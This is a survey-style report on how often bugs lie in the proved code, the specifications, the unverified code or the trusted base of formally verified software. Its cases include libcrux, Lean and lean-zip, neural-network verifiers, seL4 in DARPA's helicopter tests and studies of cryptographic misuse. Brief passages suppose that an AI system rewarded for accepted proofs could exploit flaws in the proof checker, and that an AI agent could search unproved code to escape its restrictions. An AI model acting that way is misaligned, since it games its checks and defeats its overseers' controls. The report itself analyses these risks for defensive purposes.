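Admitted proofs also explain the false lemma, which was about unpacking bytes into 12-bit numbers. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma claimed that each fits in a single bit. The build settings classed the module as slow and admitted its proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test in the repository that turned on full checking. The project's status page listed the module as fully verified, although the file's header gave its status as "Lax".

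The remaining fault was in the formal model that the ML-DSA proofs used for a processor instruction. The model defined the product of x and y as x². An annotation hid this definition from the automatic solver, which instead used axioms for ordinary multiplication. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof about this version of the code would rest on a false foundation.

In strict logic this is right, because the axioms contradict the definition and anything follows from a contradiction. The practical damage was probably smaller. The running code never used the definition, and the processor does compute x times y, so a proof that used only those axioms would have described the correct operation. The contradiction could affect a proof only if the proof also used the hidden definition.

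Three of these four faults were errors in the definitions that the proofs relied on, and the fourth was a lemma that nobody had checked. None involved code breaking a correct specification after F* had checked the proof. Symbolic Software does not attribute any wrong output to the faults in its accounts. They still matter, because a user who read "fully verified" on the status page would have believed that someone had checked a proof.

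### Bhargavan's reply

Bhargavan answered the first reports on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledges a bug in a fallback routine he had written for a platform-specific instruction and another in an unverified wrapper, but says that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He stresses that libcrux is still in pre-release and that its guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users must also trust F*, the Rust compiler, the system libraries and hax, the tool that translates Rust into F*.

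Symbolic Software published both ML-KEM specification errors and the false lemma later the same day, in response to that sentence. It added the ML-DSA error on 19 February, and Kobeissi revised his paper until 25 June. Bhargavan's reply does not address any of the four because it came before they were published. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post on a blog that strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan's later comment to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". That comment concerns how the company announced the vulnerabilities, not whether the specifications were wrong.

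The two sides also disagree about how Cryspen handled the reports, though this doesn't affect where the bugs were. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and that Kiefer then merged the same fixes under his own name. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the company investigates.

A more important disagreement is about automatic checking. Bhargavan writes that all the code must be automatically reverified before the developers merge any proposed change. Symbolic Software reports that the default settings accept the slow modules without checking their proofs, and that nothing in the repository changes this. Both statements could be true if "all the code" meant only the modules the build was set to check, but most readers would not understand it that way. Symbolic Software (2026) objected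 from the start to Cryspen advertising libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

His claim about the verified code is defensible if it means code whose proofs F* had checked. Kobeissi has the better case on the specifications and on the status page, which called work verified when it was not. Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic code supports this reading. He found the same types of failure in both projects, but they differed in how systematically they documented the boundary, ran their proofs automatically and explained what those proofs covered. These are ordinary project management practices, and a firm choosing a library for its AI agent can ask about all of them.

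Kobeissi then examined hax in *Verification Facade* (2026). He identifies ways its 35-phase translation can lose or distort the meaning of the Rust code, and ways developers can introduce unproved facts. He wrote five example programs that compile, pass their functional tests and translate without warnings, yet contain a security gap. The examples show that hax belongs in the trusted base, but they are not additional bugs in libcrux, because he wrote them to demonstrate the problem.

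### HACL* over nine years

Bhargavan's stronger argument is about HACL*, an older library developed by researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Firefox and Linux use code from it. The project generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*. The KaRaMeL tool produces the C, while the assembly comes from separate verified versions of some algorithms, written in the Vale language. KaRaMeL also adds 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, small routines that connect the generated code to a particular platform.

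Bhargavan reports several bugs from 2017 to 2026. Users found most of them in the stubs, for example in code that handled byte order on machines the project did not test. Twice, the developers found mistakes in the high-level specifications. The verified code had apparently implemented those mistakes, so the developers had to change both the code and the proofs.

This is the developers' own record, and it does not give an exact number of bugs. It also depends on users noticing problems, and they are more likely to notice a failed decryption than a subtle leak. But the contrast between the stubs and the proved code is striking, since the stubs make up little more than 1% of the generated code. If the proofs had missed ordinary arithmetic errors, nine years of use in a major browser and operating system would probably have exposed many of them.

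Verification can also reveal bugs in other people's software. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) write in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* that their implementation helped uncover KyberSlash, a timing bug that affected several other implementations and could have let an attacker recover a private key. However, Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn constant-time code into code whose timing depends on secrets, and the proofs for libcrux do not rule this out for the compiled program.

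### lean-zip and the tools beneath it

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, and in 2026 ten AI agents used it to write and verify lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files. One of its main theorems covers any data shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, or about one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a programmer's test of lean-zip in April 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, an AI agent, would not know the code was verified and perhaps give up early. Claude then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs and watch for failures. In about 19 hours they completed 105,823,818 executions, while other tools checked for memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 test files by hand, based on known flaws in older compression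 software.

The search found two bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had not been verified and could crash when a file declared an impossible size. The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program, where an arithmetic error in a memory allocation routine could cause a buffer overflow. Every version of Lean at the time had this bug. There were no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

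The absence of memory errors is impressive, but it does not directly test the theorem, which covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed. A fuzzer mostly produces damaged files. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed wrong output that caused neither. Much of the memory safety probably came from the Lean programming language, which checks array accesses even in unverified code. This theorem alone also does not require the compressed file to follow the zlib format, so a program that returned every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it.

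A bug in the proof checker itself would be more serious, because it could invalidate any theorem. Lean's kernel is the small part of the program that checks each finished proof. Mistakes made elsewhere in Lean while constructing a proof do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the result. Lean 4.32.2, released on 28 July, fixed a flaw in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one.

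The recommended defence is to check important proofs again with an independent program. One such program, nanoda, did not have the same flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single false proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. A second checker protects well against accidents, since two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof, but less well against someone who studies both programs and designs a proof to fool them.

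This difference matters for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to have AI systems write the proofs. If training rewards an AI system for every proof that the checker accepts, the system may learn to exploit flaws in the checker. No such case appears in Lean's account of the bug, and lean-zip's agents produced a program that withstood heavy testing. But a checker for proofs by untrusted AI systems has to resist deliberate attack, which is a higher standard than catching accidental errors.

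Another flaw in Lean lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition could give different answers. Lean's optional native_decide feature runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. With that feature, the mismatch produced a contradiction, from which Lean would accept a "proof" of anything. The kernel worked as designed, but users who choose native_decide add the compiler to the trusted base. Lean can list the extra axiom on request. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

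Trail of Bits, a security company, found this flaw while using the language model GPT-5.6 for code review. Claude had found the runtime bug in under a day of fuzzing. Searching the unproved parts of a verified system evidently now takes much less effort. That helps developers who search first, but an AI agent trying to escape its restrictions could search the same parts.

### Neural networks and floating-point arithmetic

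Researchers have also tried to verify neural networks directly, and here a gap between model and program affected whole families of tools. The usual goal is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For a picture x₀, let s(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A verifier tries to prove that

s(x) > 0 for every x within distance ε of x₀

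Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. If rounding can change the margin s(x) by up to δ, a proof covers the running network only if it shows that s(x) > δ, not just that s(x) > 0.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed a practical method for finding counterexamples caused by floating-point rounding. They adjusted the brightness of a picture until a verifier could only just certify it as robust, then searched nearby for an input on which rounding changed the network's answer. This search found pictures that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. They also constructed networks that led another kind of verifier to wrong conclusions. They argue that a reliable verifier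 has to model rounding accurately or allow a safe margin for it.

A margin is hard to calculate because the result can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose that a network adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in single precision, a common format that cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Adding the first two numbers gives 2²⁴ after rounding, so the final result is 0. Adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 0, so the final result is 1. A verifier that used the second order would find no rounding error, but a chip that used the first would output 0 instead of 1.

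Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, applied this point to verifiers that already account for their own rounding. Such a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact mathematical output without bounding what a particular machine will compute. They built networks that detect features of the machine, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

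These networks were deliberately built to be adversarial, so the experiments do not measure how often an ordinary network would fail. The results matter to anyone who receives a network and its robustness certificate from an untrusted source. The fault is in the specification, and correct code and a flawless proof checker would not fix it, because the theorem describes an idealised network rather than the one the machine runs.

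### Counts by location

The table gives the counts from the four searches, along with the developers' record for HACL*. It counts the false lemma in libcrux with the specification errors because F* never checked its proof.

| Study | Method and effort | Proved code | Specification, axiom or unchecked proof | Unverified code | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: CompCert | Random programs, about six processor-years | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
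| Fonseca and colleagues: three distributed systems | Code review and testing, over eight months | 0 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Kobeissi: libcrux and hpke-rs | Reading of code and proofs, with revisions from February to June 2026 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| kirancodes.me: lean-zip | About 106 million fuzzing runs in 19 hours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bhargavan: HACL* | Bug reports over nine years | None reported | 2 | Several | None reported |

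The first four rows add up to 39 bugs, excluding CompCert's crashes, and 27 of them (69%) were in unverified code. That percentage depends on the mixture of methods used to find the bugs, because each method finds some kinds of bug far more easily than others, so it is not the probability that a bug in verified software lies outside the proof. Fuzzing could not have found the wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification, because the running program does not contain it. A person reading proofs would probably not have noticed the overflow in Lean's runtime.

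The studies also count different things. Yang and colleagues counted wrong translations, while Kobeissi counted specification errors that left the running code unaffected. The totals also depend on how far each audit went. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had reported sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects, compared with thirteen in two libraries in Kobeissi's paper.

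The studies also lack a common denominator for calculating a bug rate. Six processor-years of testing with random C programs, eight months of review and 19 hours of fuzzing can't be compared directly. The projects differ in size, age and the proportion of code they had verified, and the auditors did not choose them at random. Kobeissi, for instance, looked for errors in verified code after Bhargavan had written that there were none.

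The zero bug counts for proved code are more informative than the percentage because they recur across different methods and kinds of software. They support the view that a checked proof against a correct specification is very reliable. A firm that runs an AI agent on verified software should therefore focus most of its testing on the connecting code and on whether the specification says what the firm needs.

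## Complete systems built on verified kernels

A kernel is useful to a customer only when other software runs on it. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to build complete systems whose security depends on a small kernel. In the best-documented attempt, engineers put the seL4 kernel into a military helicopter and gave professional attackers control of part of its software.

### Security kernels before seL4

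The 1972 Air Force study that described the reference monitor led several groups to build security kernels, which were small and held all the access checks. In the late 1970s, the KSOS and UCLA Secure Unix projects put a Unix-compatible interface on such kernels, but both systems ran much more slowly than ordinary Unix. Most of the proofs showed that a formal model of the kernel's design obeyed a security policy, and researchers relied largely on testing and review to connect the model to the code.

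Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s developing a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones, so customers could keep using Digital's ordinary operating systems. Digital aimed for A1, the highest US government security rating, which required a formally verified design but not verified code. It cancelled the product in 1990, before general release, largely because it expected too few sales.

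Proofs about actual code were possible only for tiny kernels. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) names Kit as the first kernel whose program was verified directly. Kit had about 300 lines of machine language, written for an imaginary computer.

Klein, Murray and colleagues point out in *Provable Security* that even users with high security requirements want to run the software they know. That software is usually written for a mainstream operating system, so a security kernel has to host large amounts of code that nobody will ever verify.

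### Extending a proof to the whole system

Nemati (2017), in *Secure System Virtualization*, credits John Rushby with the idea of a separation kernel, which makes programs on one computer behave as if each had its own machine and could reach the others only through chosen connections. The seL4 team developed this into a method that Andronick summarises as "Componentise, Isolate, Prove". It has four steps:

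1. Divide the system into components and decide which are trusted. A component counts as trusted if it has enough authority to violate the security goal. In the invoice system, the payment component and its monitor are trusted, while the agent and its mail reader are not.
2. Give the untrusted components only access rights with which they cannot violate the goal, whatever they do. Nobody has to examine their code.
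3. Prove that the trusted components do not misuse their authority.
4. Prove that the system starts with exactly the components and rights in the design.

Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, worked out how to combine these pieces into one theorem. Let G be a condition on the state of the system, such as "the payment component has paid at most 2,000 euros today", together with whatever facts about access rights the proof needs. The fourth step of the method establishes G for the initial state s₀. The engineers must then show that every possible step from a state s to a state s′ preserves it:

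G(s₀), and G(s) ⇒ G(s′) for every step

By induction, G holds for as long as the system runs. Andronick and colleagues divide the steps into five cases, according to what is running:

- A trusted component works without interruption.
- The kernel carries out a request from a trusted component.
- An untrusted component computes.
- The kernel acts, or handles an interrupt, while an untrusted component is running.
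- An interrupt stops a trusted component partway through its work.

For untrusted components, most of the proof follows from the kernel's integrity theorem, which limits what they can change. The cases with trusted components need new proofs about those components' code. The 2012 framework was an initial version that listed the theorems a given system would need, but engineers still had to prove them.

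The method saves much work when the trusted part is small. Klein and colleagues describe a network router with fewer than 1,500 lines of trusted code apart from the kernel and about a million lines of untrusted code. But the initial configuration is harder than it looks. A design with tens of objects on a whiteboard became tens of thousands of kernel objects once the untrusted software had started. Klein and colleagues therefore proposed generating both the set-up program and its proof from a written policy. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* later presented an approach that generates code and proofs from a system's architecture.

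### The HACMS programme

The US defence research agency DARPA tested these ideas on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. The programme used ground vehicles and two aircraft: a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two optional pilots. *The HACMS program* (2017), written by programme managers Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describes the results. A red team, professionals hired to attack the vehicles, had all the source code and design documents. Physical attacks and hardware flaws were out of scope.

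The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight control and radio code, in Ivory, a language that produces C code without memory errors such as buffer overflows. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved that it was memory-safe, that it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that its motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the aircraft. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The red team spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the aircraft by radio, but failed.

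The second phase tested isolation. The researchers gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer, which ran seL4 and communicated with the ground. One partition held the security-critical code, and another ran unverified Linux with camera software. Boeing set up Little Bird similarly. The red team now received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. Quanta Magazine (2016) dates the attack on Little Bird to the summer of 2015.

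After six weeks the attackers had not escaped from the partition or disrupted either aircraft. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

In the last phase, researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the Little Bird helicopter flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019). The attacks compromised some of the helicopter's subsystems but did not affect its safe operation.

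The proofs covered much less than the whole of either aircraft. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the quadcopter's flight computer ran eChronos, a verified real-time operating system, but Little Bird's ran VxWorks, a commercial system without such a proof. They accepted this because the mission computer stood between VxWorks and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also unverified, except for the code that components used to communicate on seL4.

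The system-level proofs used assume-guarantee contracts, and engineers could establish the contracts of the lowest-level components by testing. The proofs also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. This is reasonable for a military drone, but the same assumption about an AI agent would leave its decisions unchecked.

### How much the attacks prove

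The red team's failures are good evidence that security improved greatly, because attackers with the same documents had taken over the original quadcopter. They are weaker evidence for the value of formal proof, because the researchers had changed the processor, operating system, programming language and handling of radio messages. Ordinary authentication, without any proof, might have stopped the original takeover. A test of the proof's effect would have compared seL4 with a carefully built but unverified kernel, and Fisher and colleagues report no such comparison.

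There were also few tests. If a six-week attack had a 50% chance of success, two independent attacks would both fail a quarter of the time. DARPA later let anyone at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference try to break into the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine. That is some further evidence of its security, although attackers at a conference have far less time than six weeks.

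The attacks on the Linux partition were most useful for testing the proof's assumptions. The isolation theorem already covers every program that could run there, but the red team could still have exploited a misconfigured access right, a faulty driver or a processor that behaved differently from the proof's model of it.

The red team's account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less favourable than the managers'. It credits the builders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. Tests after each phase had uncovered many others, which the builders removed. The two accounts are compatible because not every vulnerability lets an attacker take over a vehicle, and because Draper's report also covers the ground vehicles.

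Some of the remaining problems were in specifications. The attackers made one aircraft violate its geofence, and they made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. A proof would not catch such a mistake. A vehicle moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the vehicle is moving at 10 metres a second, a designer who assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared will calculate a stopping distance of 10 metres. If the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the vehicle needs 20 metres. Software that always brakes 10 metres before an obstacle would meet its specification, but the vehicle would still hit the obstacle.

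Communications caused further vulnerabilities, because the programme had excluded many aspects of their security early on. Draper Laboratory also warns that non-experts in the verification tools could believe the tools provided stronger guarantees than they did.

The Linux partition is the closest parallel to a language model, since both can be assumed to do anything their access rights allow. But the helicopter could fly without its camera software, whereas an AI agent can't do its job without its model. Isolating a compromised model therefore protects the rest of the system but doesn't keep the agent working.

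### Configuration errors and fine print

Most users of seL4 do not have a team of its developers to set it up. In a 2022 talk, Andronick warned them against four inferences, the first being that any downloaded copy of seL4 is a verified kernel. The proofs cover only particular combinations of processor and build options, though others also compile and run. For example, real-time systems may need a variant called MCS, which also prevents one program from using up another's share of processor time, but its verification was still in progress in 2025.

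Whether a system built on a verified configuration enforces isolation depends on the access rights its designer chose. The second mistaken inference is that such a system necessarily enforces it. The effects of an access right are not always obvious. In seL4, the right to send a message authorises changes to the channel, the sender's state, the receiver's state and the receiver's message buffer. An engineer who assumes that sending affects only the channel will misjudge what an untrusted program can change.

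Even the kernel's developers misjudged some access rights. Klein and colleagues compared seL4's specification with their intended access rules and found that a program with a read-only capability to a thread could obtain a read-write one. Another nominally read-only capability allowed state changes. The C code had already been proved to match the specification, so it implemented both mistakes. The developers had stopped using these rights in their own designs, so nobody had noticed. They simplified the interface, and adapting the proof took less than a person-week.

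Andronick also warns that "verified" does not mean free of bugs and does not mean the same thing in every product. One supplier may have checked only that its program never divides by zero, while another has proved that all of its program's behaviour matches a specification.

Few people can check what "verified" means for a given kernel. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

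In 2012, seL4's developers completed an information-flow proof and warned that it could miss a channel through a processor register that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the processor type for which they had verified the kernel. ARM processors keep a small record that helps programs update shared memory safely, and the kernel did not clear it when switching between programs. One program could have used the record to signal to another that was supposed to be isolated from it. The proof missed the channel because its model of the hardware did not include the record.

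Nemati's work on a different kernel exposed a larger omission of the same kind. He and his colleagues built a hypervisor, a kernel that runs whole operating systems as guests, and verified that it isolated the guests' memory. He also describes an attack that breaches isolation through the processor's cache, a small, fast copy of recently used memory. The attack invalidates proofs that use a model without caches, so the researchers developed countermeasures and a way to repair such proofs by including caches in the security property.

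Proofs can also require changes to a system that don't improve its security. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish the changes a proof requires (P) from the changes that stop real attacks (A). Ideally the two sets would be the same. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be disabled, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. This restriction may not benefit a system that only needs to keep programs' memory separate, but no theorem covers the system without it. A change in P can even do harm. The scheduler that seL4's developers introduced for the same proof may have created new timing channels, which the proof cannot detect.

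### What a verified line costs

Estimates of the work behind seL4's correctness proof range from 11 to 25 person-years, probably because some include general research and tools. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $362 per line of code for correctness and $78 for the security proofs, a total of $440 per line, or about $3.7 million for 8,500 lines. It compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for designing, building and certifying software to EAL6, a high security grade that requires less formal evidence. The comparison is inexact because the paper's figures cover only the proofs. Several of the authors worked for General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4.

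They also predicted that a similar project would cost about half as much, or $200 per line. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) still cites a 2009 estimate of about $350 per line rather than a new measurement, so there is little evidence on whether the predicted saving happened.

Proof effort also varies with the kind of software. Fisher and colleagues count 480,000 lines of proof for seL4's 10,000 lines of code, or 48 to 1. For the certiKOS hypervisor, they count 18,500 lines of proof for 2,000 lines of code, or about 9 to 1. They suggest that seL4's higher ratio may reflect its greater maturity, since certiKOS was a research prototype.

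None of these figures can simply be multiplied up to the size of a complete operating system. Heiser and colleagues report that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If a specification of size n divides into k equal parts that engineers can verify separately, the effort falls from n² to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

If proof effort grows with the square of code size, verifying a system as ten equal, separate modules would take a tenth of the effort of verifying it as a whole, before the additional work of proving that the modules fit together. The saving depends on narrow interfaces and on isolation between the modules, which a verified kernel can provide.

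Maintenance adds to the cost. According to Potts and colleagues, one advantage of formal proof is that engineers can rerun the proof after a change and see at once whether a guarantee has broken. Murray and van Oorschot point out that changing a single line can invalidate large amounts of reasoning. Both are right, but the second effect will matter more to a firm that updates its software every week than to one that builds helicopters.

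### LionsOS and current deployments

More than a decade after its verification, seL4 is still not widely used. Heiser, who helped create it, and his colleagues blame its very low-level interface, which leaves even memory management to the programs running on it. They call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" and say that companies appear to have abandoned a number of seL4 projects after a few years. In response, they developed LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 for embedded computers such as those in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

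LionsOS divides its services into small, single-purpose modules. For a network card, some modules share the card between programs and another operates it. The module that operates the card handles only the addresses of data buffers and has no access to their contents, so a bug cannot let it read messages directly. The card could still reach other memory through direct memory access unless hardware restricts it.

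Dividing a system so finely makes the processor switch between modules more often, and each switch takes 400 to 600 cycles on seL4. In tests with frequent switching, LionsOS still outperformed Linux and the other systems Heiser and colleagues compared. Slowness had hurt the security kernels of the 1970s, so this result removes one old objection to the approach.

LionsOS does not yet have the kind of proof that the kernel has. Heiser and colleagues designed its modules to be easy to verify but left verification out of scope "for now". They also say that seL4 is used in military aircraft and, more recently, in commercial electric cars. The table compares what has been proved about these systems and about Nemati's hypervisor.

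| System | Use | What is proved | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in Little Bird | Military test aircraft | Kernel isolation and the code for communication between components on seL4 | VxWorks, Linux and most of the build tool |
| seL4 in electric cars | Commercial vehicles | The kernel, if the car uses a verified configuration | Other software, unless its makers verify it separately |
| LionsOS | Embedded computers | The kernel beneath it, on the same condition | Drivers, file systems and network services, as of 2025 |
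| Nemati's hypervisor | Research on running Linux on ARM processors | Memory isolation, from a model down to machine code | Cache effects, in the original proof |

An AI agent could run on a system like LionsOS, but only within limits its designer fixed in advance. The components and their connections are known when engineers configure the system, although some components can be placeholders for programs that arrive later. If the invoice agent wrote a new tool for itself, the tool could run in a placeholder with no route to the bank. The initial configuration is easier to check because the set of components doesn't grow while the agent works, but an agent that legitimately needs a new connection must wait for a person to reconfigure the system.

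## Applications built on trusted libraries, protocols and languages

Few programmers set up a verified kernel such as seL4, but many call a cryptographic library, rely on a security protocol or write in a language that checks their code. Researchers have studied these cases far more often than systems built on seL4. Most of the foundations they studied were trusted, in that experts had written them and many people relied on them, but nobody had proved the code correct. The results still matter for verified layers, because a program that gives a library a predictable key makes the same mistake whether or not the library has a proof.

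### Mistakes in libraries and in the programs that call them

Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, began with 337 entries about cryptographic problems in the CVE database, a public register of software vulnerabilities. The entries dated from January 2011 to May 2014. They left out 68, mostly bugs that let an attacker crash a program without breaking its cryptography, and sorted the other 269 by the part of the system that contained the mistake:

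- 7 were in primitives, the basic algorithms such as the AES cipher.
- 39 were in protocol libraries, which combine primitives to do a complete job, such as setting up a secure connection.
- 223 were in applications that should have used these libraries correctly.

Applications therefore accounted for 83% of the vulnerabilities. Lazar and colleagues describe these as misuses of libraries, but in 79 cases the application had not encrypted the data. For example, it sent passwords over an open connection or stored them as plain text. Without those cases, applications accounted for 144 of 190 vulnerabilities, or 76%. The largest groups among the 144 were inadequate certificate checks (42), weak ciphers (35) and secret keys written into the program (25).

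These are counts of reported vulnerabilities, not rates. There are far more applications than libraries, so applications could have most of the vulnerabilities even if a typical application were safer than a typical library. The counts also don't measure harm. One library bug, a duplicated line in Apple's code, made the company's phones and computers accept invalid certificates for over a year. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn’t Roll Your Own Crypto*, warn that a vulnerability in any one of a few widely used libraries could compromise a significant share of web traffic.

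Verifying every library in the sample could have prevented at most 46 of the 269 vulnerabilities. Ten of those 46 were timing leaks, which the proofs for some verified libraries address directly.

### Android apps and certificate checks

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) examined finished programs for mistakes instead of relying on reports. An automated tool analysed 11,748 Google Play apps that used Android's cryptographic functions, which were trusted but not verified. The tool checked for mistakes such as constant keys and weak methods of turning a password into a key, and found at least one mistake in 10,327 of the apps (88%).

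A very common mistake was to use AES in a mode called ECB, which was the default. AES encrypts one 16-byte block at a time, and the mode determines how a program applies it to longer messages. In ECB mode, the program encrypts each block Pᵢ separately with the same key k:

Cᵢ = E_k(Pᵢ)

Identical blocks of text therefore produce identical blocks of ciphertext. Suppose the firm with the invoice agent encrypts its payment records this way, and each account number fills one block. Someone who sees only the encrypted records cannot read the account numbers, but can tell which payments went to the same account.

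Egele and colleagues judged the apps by standard definitions of security that rule this out. One of them, IND-CPA, lets an attacker choose two messages of equal length and see the encryption of one. A scheme meets the definition if the attacker can't identify which message was encrypted noticeably more often than by guessing. ECB fails because the encryption of a message with two identical blocks is easy to distinguish from the encryption of one with two different blocks. A verified implementation of AES would not help, because it would produce the same ciphertext.

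The 88% counts apps that misused cryptography, not apps that an attacker could have broken. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) points out that studies of this kind had reported misuse in 87% to 96% of apps without examining whether the findings were valid or severe. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes one such check, in which researchers took apart 28 apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable, though some of the attacks would first have required extra privileges on the phone. The mistake may also lie in a third-party library inside the app rather than in the code its own programmers wrote, so *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) traced mistakes to their source.

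Certificate checks failed in software that handled money. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. The program has to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name matches the server it is trying to reach. If it skips either check, it can connect to an impostor even when the encryption works correctly.

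In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested certificate checking in software other than web browsers. They found it "completely broken" in many security-critical applications and libraries, including Amazon's and PayPal's toolkits for sending payment details from online shops to payment gateways. They identified particular products and did not measure a failure rate across a random sample, so their results show that the problem affected important software but not how common it was.

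The low-level protocol code was mostly sound, according to Edge (2012), reporting on the study for the Linux news site LWN. The trouble came from interfaces that developers commonly misunderstood. One option in libcurl, a popular library for transferring data, controlled whether a program compared the name in the certificate with the name of the server. It took three values: 0 turned the comparison off, 2 turned it on, and 1 made only a weaker check. Daniel Stenberg (2012), curl's main developer, explained on the project's mailing list that some programmers had treated the option as true or false. They set it to "true", which counts as 1, and so got the weaker check instead of the full comparison they wanted.

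### Whether simpler libraries prevent mistakes

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar et al., 2017) reports a controlled experiment, used because surveys of finished programs cannot easily separate the effects of a confusing library from those of a careless programmer. The researchers recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub and assigned each of them one of five libraries for common encryption tasks. The tasks covered symmetric encryption, which uses one secret key, and asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key and a private one.

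Libraries with fewer options prevented developers from choosing insecure settings. But developers using these libraries still struggled when the documentation lacked examples or the library had no function for a related job, such as storing a key safely. In about a fifth of the tasks they got working, developers believed their code was secure when it was not.

Lazar and colleagues give the Keyczar library as an example of a simple design. It offers the programmer only two operations, encrypt and decrypt. It sets the cipher and mode and reads the key from a separate file, so a programmer who uses it as intended cannot select ECB or write the key into the program. Someone still has to protect the key file, and a program that never calls Keyczar gets no benefit from it.

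### The proofs behind WPA2

The evidence for WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, was stronger than for these libraries because researchers had proved properties of its design, although not of the code in each phone and router. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This "four-way handshake" confirms that both sides know a shared secret and gives them a fresh key for the session. A separate encryption protocol then uses the key to protect the data.

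Vanhoef (2017) reports that a 2005 proof established that the key negotiated over Wi-Fi stays secret, and that researchers had separately proved the encryption protocol secure. Yet *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using.

Reinstalling the key also reset a counter that supplied nonces. A nonce is a number that a program must use only once with a given key. The encryption protocol turns the key k and the nonce n into a stream of bits s(k, n), and combines this with the message m:

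c = m ⊕ s(k, n)

Here ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If two messages use the same key and the same nonce, the streams cancel out:

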